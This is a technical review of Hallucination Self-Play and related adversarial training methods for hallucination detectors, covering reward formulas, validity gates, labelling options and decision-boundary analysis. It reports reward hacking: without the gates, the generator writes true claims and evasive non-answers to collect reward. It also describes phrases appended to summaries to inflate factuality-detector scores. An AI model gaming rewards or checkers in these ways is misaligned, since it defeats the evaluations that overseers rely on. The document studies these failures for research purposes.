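$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\min\big(w_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(w_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(M_\theta\,\|\,M_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

$$w_i=\frac{M_\theta(o_i\mid x)}{M_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the input, *o*<sub>i</sub> is an output, *M*<sub>old</sub> is the model that produced the group, and *M*<sub>θ</sub> is the model after adjustment. The ratio *w*<sub>i</sub> measures how much more likely *M*<sub>θ</sub> is than *M*<sub>old</sub> to produce *o*<sub>i</sub>. Multiplying it by the advantage gives a term that increases as good outputs become more likely and bad ones less likely. Clipping limits the change in each update. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, this term stops increasing once a good output is 1.2 times as likely as it was under *M*<sub>old</sub>.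 The last term penalizes moving too far from *M*<sub>ref</sub>, the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the penalty's strength.

Unlike DPO with HaluCheck's fixed pairs, GRPO compares the model's own outputs, so the comparisons change as it learns.

### What the generator earns for a false claim

During the generator's stage, the frozen detector gives ten verdicts on each claim. It samples its outputs with some randomness, so the verdicts can differ. If *a* is the share of verdicts that catch the hallucination, the generator's reward is

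$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a=0\\ 1-a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the generator writes four claims in answer to one question. The table shows the reward for each claim and the advantage GRPO would compute for it relative to the group. HSP uses groups of eight, but the calculation is the same.

| Times caught out of 10 | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.98 |
| 1 | 0.9 | +1.23 |
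| 3 | 0.7 | +0.74 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.98 |

These figures are for the case where all four claims pass HSP's validity check. Failing the check reverses the sign of a claim's reward, and a trivial or evasive answer earns −1.

GRPO discourages a claim that always fools the detector as strongly as one that never does. This rule comes from *Absolute Zero* (2025), where a language model invents programming tasks and then tries to solve them. The model earns no reward for inventing a task it never solves, because such a task offers little to learn from. A detector trained with GRPO likewise learns little from a claim it misses on every attempt, because all its attempts then get an advantage of zero.

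A claim that the detector never flags may be faithful, rather than a hallucination that fooled it. *Absolute Zero* avoids this ambiguity because it runs the program to establish the right answer, so an unsolved task is still valid. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) deals with a similar ambiguity by checking that a problem is valid before treating a failure to solve it as evidence that it is hard.

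The drawback of this rule is that it excludes the detector's worst blind spots from training, even though the min-max objective would select those claims first. Suppose a detector can't recognize reversed relations at all. The generator gets no reward for writing them, and step 4 discards any it does write, so the detector doesn't train on them. They can enter the training data only if training on other errors first teaches the detector to catch some of them.

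Claims that the detector catches only occasionally are also likely to drop out. If each verdict independently catches a claim with probability *p*, the chance that all ten miss it is (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>. This is 35% when *p* is 0.1 and 60% when *p* is 0.05. Taking this into account, the generator's average reward for such a claim is

$$(1-p)-(1-p)^{10}$$

The average peaks at about 0.70 when *p* is about 0.23. The best strategy is therefore to write claims that the detector catches nearly a quarter of the time, even though a single claim earns the most when the detector catches it once in ten attempts.

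The claims that HSP kept for training were easier than this. In a test with the 4-billion-parameter model, their average reward was 0.288, so the detector caught them about 71% of the time.

At least one experiment may not have followed the published formula. Yang and colleagues report an average reward of 1.000 over 500 claims for a variant without the validity check, but with ten verdicts per claim, the formula can't give more than 0.9. The reported average would make sense if this variant gave the full reward for claims that the detector never caught.

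### What the detector earns for a verdict

The detector's reward is simpler. It earns 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if not:

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat{y}=y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The detector still lists hallucinated passages, but the reward depends only on whether the list is empty. For example, a text might claim that the museum sold a sea chart to Anna Visser, who lives in Rotterdam, when the part about Rotterdam is wrong. A detector that marks "sea chart" as the hallucination still earns the full reward. Training can therefore reinforce a correct verdict reached for the wrong reason.

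*SOPO* (2026) uses a stricter reward, the F1 score between the passages the detector marks and those human annotators marked. If neither marked anything, the reward is 1. Marking "sea chart" in the museum claim would give a reward of 0. But this reward requires accurate annotations for every training example. Yang and colleagues judged that a small generator could not reliably both write a hallucination and mark its location, so they have it write only the claim.

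The faithful half of the training data comes from the base model, which is instructed to stick to the passages when answering the same kind of questions. Yang and colleagues filter these answers against HotpotQA's correct ones. They don't use the correct answers as faithful examples because those are much shorter than a language model's usual responses, and a detector could learn to treat short answers as faithful and long ones as hallucinated.

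Keeping the two halves equal also matters for stability. *RL Tango* (2025) trains a generator and a verifier together, but they cooperate to improve the generator's reasoning. Early in training, most of the generator's solutions were wrong, so most of the verifier's labels were negative. With ordinary GRPO, this imbalance could make the verifier collapse.

In HSP, the trained generator writes the hallucinated claims and the original base model writes the faithful ones, so the detector might still learn to recognize which model wrote a claim rather than whether the claim is hallucinated. The adversarial training offers some protection, because the generator can get a higher reward in the next round by dropping any pattern that identifies its text.

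### Other systems that train on a detector's mistakes

*DUEL* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is the system closest to HSP, but it compares claims with images instead of documents. It starts with two copies of a model that can read text and images. One copy, the Challenger, writes a true claim about an image and then edits it slightly to make it false. The other, the Solver, judges both claims. *DUEL* labels each claim according to what the Challenger was told to write, without separately checking that the edited claim is false.

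The Challenger earns more when the Solver does badly, and it also receives a bonus for keeping the edit small. If *d* is the number of word-level changes divided by the length of the longer claim, the bonus is

$$e^{-5d}$$

multiplied by a weight of 0.2. Before weighting, changing one word in ten gives a bonus of 0.61, and changing five gives 0.08. Small edits are meant to stop the Solver from spotting false claims by their wording alone. But the smallest possible edit is no edit. An exact copy of the true claim would earn the full bonus, and a Solver that gave both copies the same verdict would get one of them wrong. The Challenger's prompt asks for a false claim, but nothing in the reward enforces this.

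Qiu and colleagues also change the Solver's reward so that it can learn from groups in which every verdict is the same. They multiply the usual +1 or −1 by a number that is larger when the Solver was less confident in the text it wrote, so rewards differ even within these groups. This formula gives hesitant answers larger rewards when correct and larger penalties when wrong, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as penalizing confident errors.

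The Solver's average accuracy on eight tests of visual reasoning rose from 64.6% to 66.0%. Pairing true and false claims seems to have mattered most, since removing the pairing lowered accuracy on questions about charts by 2.8 points. The main experiments do not include a frozen Challenger, so they can't show how much the competition contributed. The eight tests also don't measure hallucination detection directly.

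*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) applies a similar idea to mathematics. A generator is trained to alter a correct step in a solution so that the step becomes wrong but the checker still accepts it. The reward is 1 if the altered step is wrong and the checker accepts it, 0 if the checker catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct. Errors that the checker always misses therefore receive the highest reward, whereas HSP gives them no reward.

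This reward is safe only if something other than the checker can determine whether a step is correct. Juneja and colleagues use an algorithm that compares features of the altered step, such as nouns, numbers and the order of operations, with those of a reference solution. Such a reference is harder to find for claims about a document, because a document supports many claims and no list of them exists.

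Other systems give the generator written feedback instead of updating its parameters. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) builds a test set of errors in image captions this way. One language model inserts errors, and GPT-5.2 tries to find them without seeing the image. The first model then receives a list of the errors that GPT-5.2 found, with the reasons, and tries again. Any error that GPT-5.2 can find is detectable from the text alone, so the procedure removes a shortcut that would let a detector succeed without looking at the image. A similar filter could be useful for document-based detectors, since the one that Chundru and Biswas trained on HaluEval hardly needed the source passages.

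*A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection* (2025) also improves its generator through prompts. A language model summarizes the weaknesses that other models found in a fake article, then suggests changes to the instructions that produced it. The generator needs no training, but it can improve only as far as better instructions allow.

### Choices in designing the game

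The systems that train both the generator and the detector differ in when they update each model, whether the two roles share parameters, and which errors they reward most.

| System | Order of updates | Models | Most profitable result for the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | One full stage for the generator, then one for the detector | Two copies of one base model | The detector catches a valid hallucination once in ten attempts |
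| Qiu and colleagues | Both in the same loop, with the Challenger updated every second time | Two copies of one base model | The Solver errs and the edit is small |
| Juneja and colleagues | Five updates for one model, then five for the other | Two models built on Llama-3.1-8B | The checker accepts a wrong step |
| *Absolute Zero* | Both roles together | One model in both roles | The model solves the task rarely, but more than never |

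Long alternating stages are easier to manage because each model trains against a fixed opponent. But the generator can spend a whole stage exploiting one weakness of an outdated detector. Yang and colleagues found that the claims from an updated generator soon became too easy for the detector to learn much more from. Shorter stages keep the two models more closely matched, but each model's opponent changes more often.

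Either arrangement can cycle. A detector might learn to catch swapped names, face mostly wrong numbers in the next round, and get worse at catching swapped names, so the generator could return to swapping them. To prevent this forgetting, Juneja and colleagues train their checker on errors from past generators as well as the current one. They also use an optimization method that takes previous updates into account, which is meant to reduce cycling. HSP's loop, as described, uses hallucinations only from the latest generator.

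Reinforcement learning suits the generator because no one can supply the ideal deceptive claim to imitate. The choice is less obvious for the detector, but supervised fine-tuning would need a correct output to copy, including the hallucinated passages and any reasoning, and HSP's generator provides neither. Si and colleagues solve a similar problem by getting explanations from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, before starting reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues also argue that supervised training on adversarial examples can harm generalization, but they don't report a version of the game that uses supervised training.

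With supervised training, a classifier can learn from an example that it always gets wrong, as long as the label is correct, and its loss is especially large on such examples. GRPO can reinforce a correct verdict only after the model has produced one. HSP therefore excludes never-caught claims partly because of how it trains its detector. A detector that outputs a single score could learn from these claims if their labels were reliable.

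Sharing a base model saves the cost of using a stronger one and gives the generator and detector similar starting abilities. But if the base model can't recognize a certain kind of error, the generator may rarely write it and the detector may never catch it. In *Absolute Zero*, the two roles share all parameters, so an update for one also changes the other. In HSP, the two models have separate parameters after the start and exchange only claims and rewards.

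To choose claims for training the detector, HSP scores each new claim with the previous detector and keeps those with a positive reward. This removes claims that would probably waste a training group, because the detector learns nothing from a group if it gets all eight attempts right. The chance of that is about 66% for a claim the detector catches 95% of the time, but only about 6% for a claim it catches 71% of the time, which is the average among the claims HSP keeps.

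*WIST* (2026) applies a similar rule. It uses one model to write questions about web documents and then answer them without seeing the documents. Training skips a document if the model's success doesn't vary between attempts at any valid question about it.

Selection can discard most of what the generator writes. In HSP's test with the 4-billion-parameter model, only 91 of 500 claims received a positive reward. At that rate, the generator would have to write about 27,000 claims to fill the hallucinated half of a 10,000-example training set.

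### Whether the generator needs to keep learning

Training a generator takes a lot of compute, so a fixed one would be preferable if it worked as well. Yang and colleagues tested this by using the untrained base model as the generator in both rounds, with the same total amount of reinforcement learning. On LLM-AggreFact, the detector's macro-F1 was 83.3 after one round and 73.6 after two. With HSP, it was 83.8 and 84.4. They conclude that the detector improves over several rounds because the generator develops.

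HSP's practical advantage is smaller than the gap in second-round scores, because someone using the fixed generator could stop after one round, when HSP leads by only 1.1 points. The fall of almost ten points may reflect unstable training. A lack of difficult claims does not easily explain it, since training on claims that the detector always catches should have little effect.

*Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) separates the benefit of training on hard cases from the benefit of having a live opponent. In controlled comparisons on legal arguments, adding the opponent and a reward for withstanding its attacks did not reliably help when the rest of the training stayed the same. Legal argument is very different from checking a claim against a document, but the distinction applies to both. HSP's experiment used a fixed generator with no training,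 so it can't show whether a generator trained once would work as well as one retrained in every round.

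## Making sure the generated errors are real errors

Hallucination Self-Play (HSP) labels all of its generator's claims as hallucinated. A label is right only if the source doesn't support the claim. But rewarding the generator for fooling the detector encourages it to write claims that the source does support, since those are the easiest to get past a good detector.

Suppose the generator has to say who bought the museum's sea chart, and it correctly names Anna Visser. A good detector accepts the claim, but the reward counts this as a missed hallucination. The generator therefore learns to write more claims like it, and the claim can enter the detector's training data labeled as a hallucination. The detector then earns a reward for flagging a claim that the source supports. Yang and colleagues call this reward hacking, the general term for earning a high reward without doing what the reward's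 designers intended.

HSP's reward formula gives some protection, because a claim the detector never flags gets no reward. But a true claim the detector wrongly flags once in ten attempts gets a reward of 0.9. The true claims with the highest rewards are therefore ones the detector already sometimes misjudges, and training on them makes this worse. If the detector flags such a claim in one of eight attempts, its training strongly reinforces that false alarm and discourages the seven correct verdicts.

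### Two gates and a penalty

To prevent this, HSP pays the generator for fooling the detector only if the claim passes at least one of two gates.

The missing-answer gate passes a claim that does not contain the correct answer from HotpotQA. A program first searches the claim for the exact answer. The base model then checks whether the claim gives the answer in another form, such as an abbreviation or alias.

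The new-entity gate passes a claim that mentions an entity found in neither the question nor the passages. HSP finds entities with a standard tool from the software library spaCy, which marks dates and quantities as well as names.

A claim that fails both gates gets a reward of 0, because the formula multiplies its reward by zero. Yang and colleagues describe this as a penalty, though the result is never negative. A zero still discourages the claim if others in its group get higher rewards.

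With only the gates in place, the generator took another shortcut by refusing to answer or writing something empty. These responses passed the missing-answer gate because they didn't contain the correct answer. Yang and colleagues therefore added a reward of −1 for trivial or evasive answers. A keyword search finds refusals, and the base model judges whether other responses avoid the question. The model's instructions include a question about the year the chemist William Crookes died. A response that only calls him a prominent chemist of the mid-19th century is evasive, while one that gives the wrong year is a hallucination.

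Here is how the safeguards would treat four answers to the question "Who bought the sea chart that the town museum sold in 2019?"

| Claim | Correct answer missing? | New entity? | Evasive? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Visser bought the sea chart. | No | No | No | 0 |
| The builder of the museum's new roof bought the sea chart. | Yes | No | No | Depends on the detector |
| Anna Visser, who lives in Rotterdam, bought the sea chart. | No | Yes | No | Depends on the detector |
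| A collector bought the sea chart. | Yes | No | Yes | −1 |

The passage supports the claims about Anna Visser alone and about an unnamed collector, and neither gets a positive reward. The other two claims are real hallucinations, and each passes a different gate.

### What happens without the safeguards

Yang and colleagues removed the safeguards in turn and had each version of the generator answer 500 held-out questions. They counted the usable claims, meaning those with a positive reward, and checked ten claims from each version by hand.

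| Version | Real hallucinations among 10 checked | Usable claims out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Full HSP | 9 | 91 |
| Without the gates | 0 | 500 |
| Without the trivial-answer penalty | 7 | 277 |
| Without either | 0 | 500 |

Without the gates, the generator had stopped writing hallucinations, and every claim it wrote would have entered the training data with the wrong label.

Ten claims is a small sample, so the percentages are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98% for nine out of ten, and from 0% to 28% for zero out of ten. These intervals do not overlap, so the gates clearly work. The evidence for the trivial-answer penalty is weaker because the interval for seven out of ten, 40% to 89%, overlaps the one for nine out of ten. If 80% of the claims from both versions were real hallucinations, a gap of at least two claims would appear by chance about 39% of the time.

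The penalty also removes a lot of potentially useful data. If the percentages were exact and applied to the usable claims, the full system would supply about 82 real hallucinations and 9 mislabelled claims. Without the penalty, it would supply about 194 real hallucinations and 83 mislabelled claims. Yang and colleagues did not train detectors on the data from these versions, so it is unclear how much the extra mislabelled claims would have hurt the detectors.

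### Hallucinations that the gates exclude

A hallucinated claim can contain the correct answer and mention only entities from the question or passages. It then fails both gates and earns nothing, however well it fools the detector. These claims about the sea chart would all be excluded:

- Anna Visser sold the sea chart to the museum in 2019. (reversed relation)
- Anna Visser bought the sea chart, but the museum did not spend the money on its roof. (negation)
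- Anna Visser bought all of the museum's sea charts. (changed qualifier)
- Anna Visser bought the sea chart in 1987. (wrong date taken from the passage)

The generator's prompt allows any of these errors, but the reward trains it to avoid them. The gates favour wrong answers and new entities over the range of errors that Yang and colleagues wanted.

Some errors of these kinds can still get through. HotpotQA includes yes-or-no questions, and if the correct answer is "yes", the response "no" passes the missing-answer gate. A reversed relation can also pass if the claim adds a new name, as in "Anna Visser sold the sea chart to the museum's branch in Rotterdam." But the detector can catch that claim from the new name alone, so it doesn't have to learn to check who sold the chart to whom.

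### Mislabelled claims in both halves of the data

The gates can also accept correct claims as errors. For example, "Anna Visser bought the sea chart 32 years after the museum opened" is true, since the museum opened in 1987 and sold the chart in 2019. But "32 years" appears nowhere in the passage, so the new-entity gate may treat it as an unsupported addition. The missing-answer gate makes a similar mistake whenever the base model fails to recognize a correct answer that is worded differently.

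Selecting claims by reward can increase the share of harmless ones. Suppose that 10% of the claims that pass a gate are harmless, and that the detector flags each harmless claim 10% of the time and each real hallucination 95% of the time. HSP discards claims that the detector flags in all ten attempts or in none, so it would keep about 65% of the harmless claims but only 40% of the real hallucinations. The harmless share would rise from 10% to about 15%. Yang and colleagues do not say whether they drew their ten hand-checked claims before or after this selection, so the training data may be less accurate than the 90% figure.

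The closest evidence on how much of this a self-play system can tolerate comes from programming. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short Python programs and predict their output. A gate admitted a program to the training data only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the gate, accuracy rose from about 14% to 67–71%, depending on the rewards. Without it, accuracy fell below 1%, even when the reward compared each prediction with the program's real output. The model had filled the training data with programs whose output varied for reasons such as random ordering, so there was no stable answer to learn.

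Pu and colleagues then let a fraction of the invalid programs through. In these runs, the model was rewarded for agreeing with its other answers.

| Invalid programs admitted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4% |
| 5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 0.4% |

With 5% of invalid programs admitted, the gap between the model's reward and its true accuracy on the training data had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44 before accuracy fell. In another run, the researchers used the strict gate for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of invalid programs. Accuracy later dropped to 48%, compared with 69% under the strict gate. Pu and colleagues contrast their results with those of Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), who trained on a fixed set of tasks and kept most of the benefit with up to 15% of the labels wrong. In self-play, admitting invalid tasks also changes what the model writes next.

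These thresholds do not apply directly to HSP. Letting through 40% of invalid programs is different from training on data that is 40% invalid, and HSP's detector is rewarded for matching a label, not for self-consistency. But HSP has a similar feedback loop, because rewarding the generator for a harmless claim makes it more likely to write similar ones.

The faithful half of HSP's training data also contains errors. Yang and colleagues filter the base model's answers and consider the remaining noise acceptable, but they give no figure for it. Models can hallucinate often even when they are simply asked to answer from documents. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports hallucination rates from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B in RAGTruth's question-answering responses. HSP uses newer base models and stricter instructions, so these figures only show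 how much the rate can vary.

A filter that checks only for the correct answer would accept "Anna Visser, who lives in Rotterdam, bought the sea chart" as faithful, even though the same sentence would count as hallucinated if the trained generator wrote it. The filter would also accept "Anna Visser sold the sea chart to the museum." The gates keep this reversed relation out of the hallucinated half, so it could enter the training data only mislabeled as faithful.

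### Human annotation

People can judge a whole claim against its source, so in principle they can certify any type of hallucination, but they are too slow to be part of the generator's reward. If HSP generates eight answers to each of 10,000 questions, one training stage requires 80,000 checks. At four minutes per check, the pace of Seo and colleagues, this would take more than 5,300 hours. People can realistically label a fixed dataset or audit a sample.

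Natural errors can take even more work to find. The two experts who annotated the authentic peer reviews for *HalluPeer* read about 58 reviews for each hallucination they found.

Human labels are also often wrong. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, annotators with two rounds of training were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. The long documents probably made the task harder. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes disagreement between annotators as systematic and cites evidence that language models can find likely label errors, which people can then review.

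The missed errors include some types that HSP's gates tend to exclude. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* compares RAGTruth's labels with a refined version that differs in 1,546 cases. In 676 of these, the original annotators had marked no hallucination. Of the 3,540 newly marked passages, 39% were unsupported generalizations and 25% were mistakes with numbers or logic. In one error the original annotators missed, the source mentioned 100 sick people (95 passengers and 5 crew), but the response gave "100 passengers and 5 crew".

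### Controlled edits of a true claim

Researchers can start with a true claim and change it in a way that is known to make it false, instead of checking a finished claim. If the source supports claim A, and claim B cannot be true when A is, then the source contradicts B. Negating A therefore gives a reliable label. Reversing a relation usually does too, although it fails for symmetrical relations such as being someone's sibling. Adding a detail is less certain, because someone still has to check that the detail appears nowhere in the source.

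*InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to create 15,660 training examples. Language models wrote summaries of news and encyclopedia articles and identified the evidence for each sentence. Three models voted on whether the evidence was sufficient, and the strongest rewrote any sentence that failed. GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet then altered the summaries using nine strategies, such as swapping entities or relations, turning a forecast into a fact, attributing one person's actions to another, and reversing the order or cause of two events. The method can therefore supply many of the errors that HSP's gates exclude. It needs several calls to language models for each example but no human labelling. Its main limitation is that it covers only errors that someone has designed an edit to produce.

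The labels are still correct only if the original claim was true and the edit introduced an error. In a human audit of 100 examples, 11 contained a flaw in a sentence labelled as supported, and 3 contained a harmless edit labelled as a hallucination. Bai and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to filter their separate test set strictly, which left 519 examples. People checked 140 of these and found only two wrong labels, both on claims labelled as faithful.

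*HalluPeer* uses a weaker check. It uses a language model to compare each edited sentence with the original, and discards the edited sentence if the two mean the same thing. But a sentence with a different meaning is not necessarily a hallucination. For example, "The museum sold a sea chart" and "The museum sold a sea chart to Anna Visser" mean different things, but the museum passage supports both.

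### A stronger model as judge

A more capable language model can check any claim without an answer key or a known starting point. Bai and colleagues paid about 2.4 cents per example to run OpenAI's o3 on their test set. At that price, checking 80,000 claims would cost about $1,900. *LEMON* (2026), which trains a detector on language models' attention patterns, used Qwen2.5-32B to label responses from three smaller models. The researchers audited 90 responses containing 220 flagged passages and considered the labels accurate enough for training.

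Such a judge is more reliable for some types of hallucination than for others. Bai and colleagues gave several models one worked example and asked them to classify the errors in their test set. The counts below come from their results.

| Judge | Reversed logic accepted as correct (out of 30) | Unsupported additions accepted as correct (out of 38) | Faithful claims flagged (out of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
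| GPT-4o | 18 | 0 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15 | 0 | 12 |
| o3 | 11 | 0 | 30 |

Reversed logic here means swapping the order of two events or the direction of cause between them, such as claiming that the museum replaced its roof before selling the chart. The judges accepted 37% to 60% of these errors as faithful, but none of the unsupported additions. If the judges replaced HSP's gates, the generator would get no reward for many real hallucinations with reversed logic. The judges also flagged 5% to 12% of the faithful claims as hallucinations, and a generator could learn to write more such claims. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but their overall accuracy would not show whether they still miss particular types of error.

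## How the game changes the detector's decision boundary

Even if every label is correct, recall may rise after self-play because the detector is better at distinguishing hallucinations from other claims, or only because it has a lower threshold for flagging claims. The mathematics of the optimal classifier helps separate these effects.

### The best possible classifier

Let *x* be a document paired with a claim. Write *q*(*x*) for the density of *x* among the hallucinated training examples, *p*(*x*) for its density among the faithful ones, and π for the hallucinated share of the training data. Suppose the detector gives *x* a probability *D* of being hallucinated. Under log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, the contribution of *x* to the average loss is

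$$-\pi\,q(x)\log D-(1-\pi)\,p(x)\log(1-D)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *D* to zero gives the value that minimizes this loss:

$$D^*(x)=\frac{\pi\,q(x)}{\pi\,q(x)+(1-\pi)\,p(x)}$$

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues proved the equivalent result for equal shares in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). The result describes an ideal classifier that can choose its answer for each *x* separately.

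The formula is easier to interpret as log-odds:

$$\log\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)}=\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The hallucinated share appears only in the first term on the right, which is the same for every claim. Changing the share therefore makes all claims look more suspicious or all look less suspicious, without changing their order. The generator affects *q*, so it can change the order.

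HSP's self-play rounds reward correct verdicts instead of using log loss. Flagging *x* earns an average reward of *D*\*, and accepting it earns 1 − *D*\*, so flagging *x* is optimal when *D*\* is above 0.5. The ideal boundary is therefore the same as under log loss, but the reward does not reward the detector for expressing uncertainty about borderline claims.

### What happens to a surface cue

Suppose the generator overuses the word "famously", which appears in 10% of hallucinated claims and 2% of faithful ones. The word has nothing to do with whether the source supports the claim. If a detector relied on this cue alone, these would be its best estimates of the probability of hallucination:

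| Training data | Hallucinated share | Claim with "famously" | Claim without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator uses the word in 10% of claims | 50% | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Generator uses it in 2% of claims | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Generator uses it in 2% of claims | 96% | 0.96 | 0.96 |

In the first row, the word is strong evidence of hallucination when it appears, though flagging claims that contain it would give an accuracy of only 54%. The detector catches more of the hallucinated claims that contain the word, so the generator gets a lower reward for them and learns to use the word less often. Once the word is equally common in hallucinated and true claims, it is useless to the detector, which must rely on other features.

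If the generator overshot and used the word in only 1% of its claims, the probability that a claim with the word is hallucinated would fall to 0.33. The detector would then treat the word as a sign of faithfulness, and the generator could gain by using it again. The word stops helping either side only when it is equally common in the generator's claims and in faithful claims.

The last row has the same useless cue, but 96% of the training claims are hallucinated. The detector's best guess is 0.96 for every claim, so it flags them all without having learned to check sources.

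### Why the detector doesn't end up guessing

In the original generative adversarial network, a generator produces imitations of real data, such as images, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from the originals. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the game's optimum is a generator that reproduces the distribution of the real data exactly. Then *q* equals *p* everywhere, and the discriminator can do no better than assign every example a probability of one half of being real. This suits their purpose because they need only the generator after training.

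HSP is used to train a detector, so its generator must not reproduce the faithful claims. If every generated claim is truly unsupported, the same pair of document and claim can't appear in both halves of the training data. Wherever *q* is positive, *p* is then zero, and the best classifier assigns a hallucination probability of 1 to hallucinated examples and 0 to faithful ones. A correct boundary therefore exists however deceptive the generator becomes, except for ambiguous claims on which people disagree.

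The generator can make individual cues useless by writing hallucinated claims that match the faithful ones in vocabulary, length, tone and number of names. Each match removes a shortcut the detector could use instead of checking the claim against the source. The hallucinated claims still lack support from the source, so with an ideal generator and detector, the game would remove every cue except whether the source supports the claim.

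This depends on the validity check. Yang and colleagues found that without HSP's gates, the generator stopped writing real hallucinations. Training the detector on those claims would have been close to training the original adversarial network, because the labels would have recorded only which model wrote each claim.

Even a small share of wrong labels can move the boundary if the errors are concentrated in one kind of claim. For example, HSP's new-entity gate may wrongly label true statements about elapsed time as hallucinated, such as a statement that a sale took place 32 years after the museum opened. If such statements make up 10% of the claims labelled hallucinated and 2% of those labelled faithful, the calculation used for "famously" gives 0.83 as the detector's best estimate of the probability that one is hallucinated. The detector therefore learns to flag these statements, although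 all of them are true.

### Claims unlike any in training

For a claim that could never appear in either half of the training data, *q* and *p* are both zero. The formula becomes 0/0, and the detector's output for that claim doesn't affect the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the discriminator doesn't need to be defined outside the data it is trained to separate.

A real detector still classifies such claims, using features it learned from other claims. Whether detection of an unseen type improves therefore depends on how those features respond to it. Suppose a detector can check whether a claim contains a noun missing from the museum passage, and whether the seller, object and buyer match the passage. It trains only on swapped entities.

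| Claim | New noun? | Seller, object and buyer match? | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2019 the museum sold a sea chart to Anna Visser. | No | Yes | Training, faithful |
| In 2019 the museum sold a globe to Anna Visser. | Yes | No | Training, first round |
| In 2019 the museum sold a roof to Anna Visser. | No | No | Training, later round |
| In 2019 Anna Visser sold a sea chart to the museum. | No | No | Test, reversed relation |
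| In 1987 the museum sold a sea chart to Anna Visser. | No | Yes | Test, wrong date |

In the first round, the detector can succeed by flagging nouns that aren't in the passage, but this rule would miss both test claims. The generator then learns to swap in objects from the passage itself, such as the roof. Flagging new nouns doesn't catch these errors, so the detector has to compare who sold what to whom with the passage. The same comparison catches the reversed relation, which was absent from training.

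Training on swapped entities doesn't help the detector catch the wrong date. Both checks give the wrong date the same result as the faithful claim, so the detector accepts it. More of this training would only make the detector more confident in its mistake.

Even the improvement on reversed relations isn't guaranteed, because a detector could also classify the training claims correctly by checking only whether the object sold was a sea chart. This narrower rule would have the same training loss but would accept the reversed relation. The game rules out cues that fail on the generator's claims, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining rules the detector learns.

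HSP's self-play data may leave a similar gap, because its gates and its filter for faithful claims check only for the correct answer and new entities. A detector could do well on this data by making the same two checks, and would then miss a reversed relation. The generator can't make these checks insufficient, because it gets no reward for a claim that passes both. HSP's detector may still catch reversed relations if it learned to from RAGTruth.

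Some evidence suggests that new words make real errors easier to detect. For *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022), human annotators made small edits to reference summaries of news articles, each meant to introduce a single error. The resulting 889 pairs cover seven types of error. *BUMP* then tested 12 automatic measures of faithfulness, and most were better at detecting errors that added new information than errors built from information in the article.

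The evaluation partly used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated text gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting as half. A random score has an AUROC of 0.5. When annotators were told which type of error to write, the best measure, QAFactEval, had an AUROC of 0.756 on errors with new information and 0.721 on errors built from the article. FactCC, the news-summary detector trained on rule-based edits, performed poorly on both and showed the opposite pattern, with 0.557 and 0.581. New words are therefore not an equally useful cue for every detector.

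### Evidence that detectors rely on surface cues

Ramprasad and Wallace tested how much existing detectors depend on such cues in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024). They trained a small neural network to predict human labels from features that can be computed without working out what a claim means, such as word overlap, entity overlap, sentence similarity, and the length of the source relative to the summary.

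They then used this network to sort test examples by difficulty. An example was easy if the network classified it correctly with reasonable confidence, medium if the network was uncertain, and hard if the network confidently misclassified it. All six detectors they tested did best on the easy examples and worse on the hard ones. UniEval, MiniCheck and a prompted GPT-4o-mini declined less than the older systems, but they also did worse when the surface features suggested the wrong label.

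Part of this drop may come from the test itself. When a human label is wrong, the network's prediction is likely to differ from it, which can put the example in the hard group. Even a perfect detector would be marked wrong on these examples. The drop still supports the idea that detectors use surface cues, but its size probably overstates how much they depend on them.

The editing experiment gives more direct evidence. Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries that people had judged unfaithful and versions that people had minimally corrected. They also had a language model rewrite the summaries in ways meant to preserve their accuracy, such as reordering sentences, replacing words with synonyms or paraphrasing. A good detector's score should change in response to the corrections but change little in response to the rewrites. The prompted GPT-4o-mini did best on this test. Several other detectors'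 scores rose sharply when the rewrite added an irrelevant sentence from the source, even though the original error remained. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to rewrites that used negation, even when the meaning stayed the same.

The researchers then searched high-scoring summaries for unusually frequent word pairs, such as "document discusses", that they could use to raise scores on purpose. Appending either "the document discusses" or a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with the document raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15 for most of the specialised detectors, about as much as correcting a factual error.

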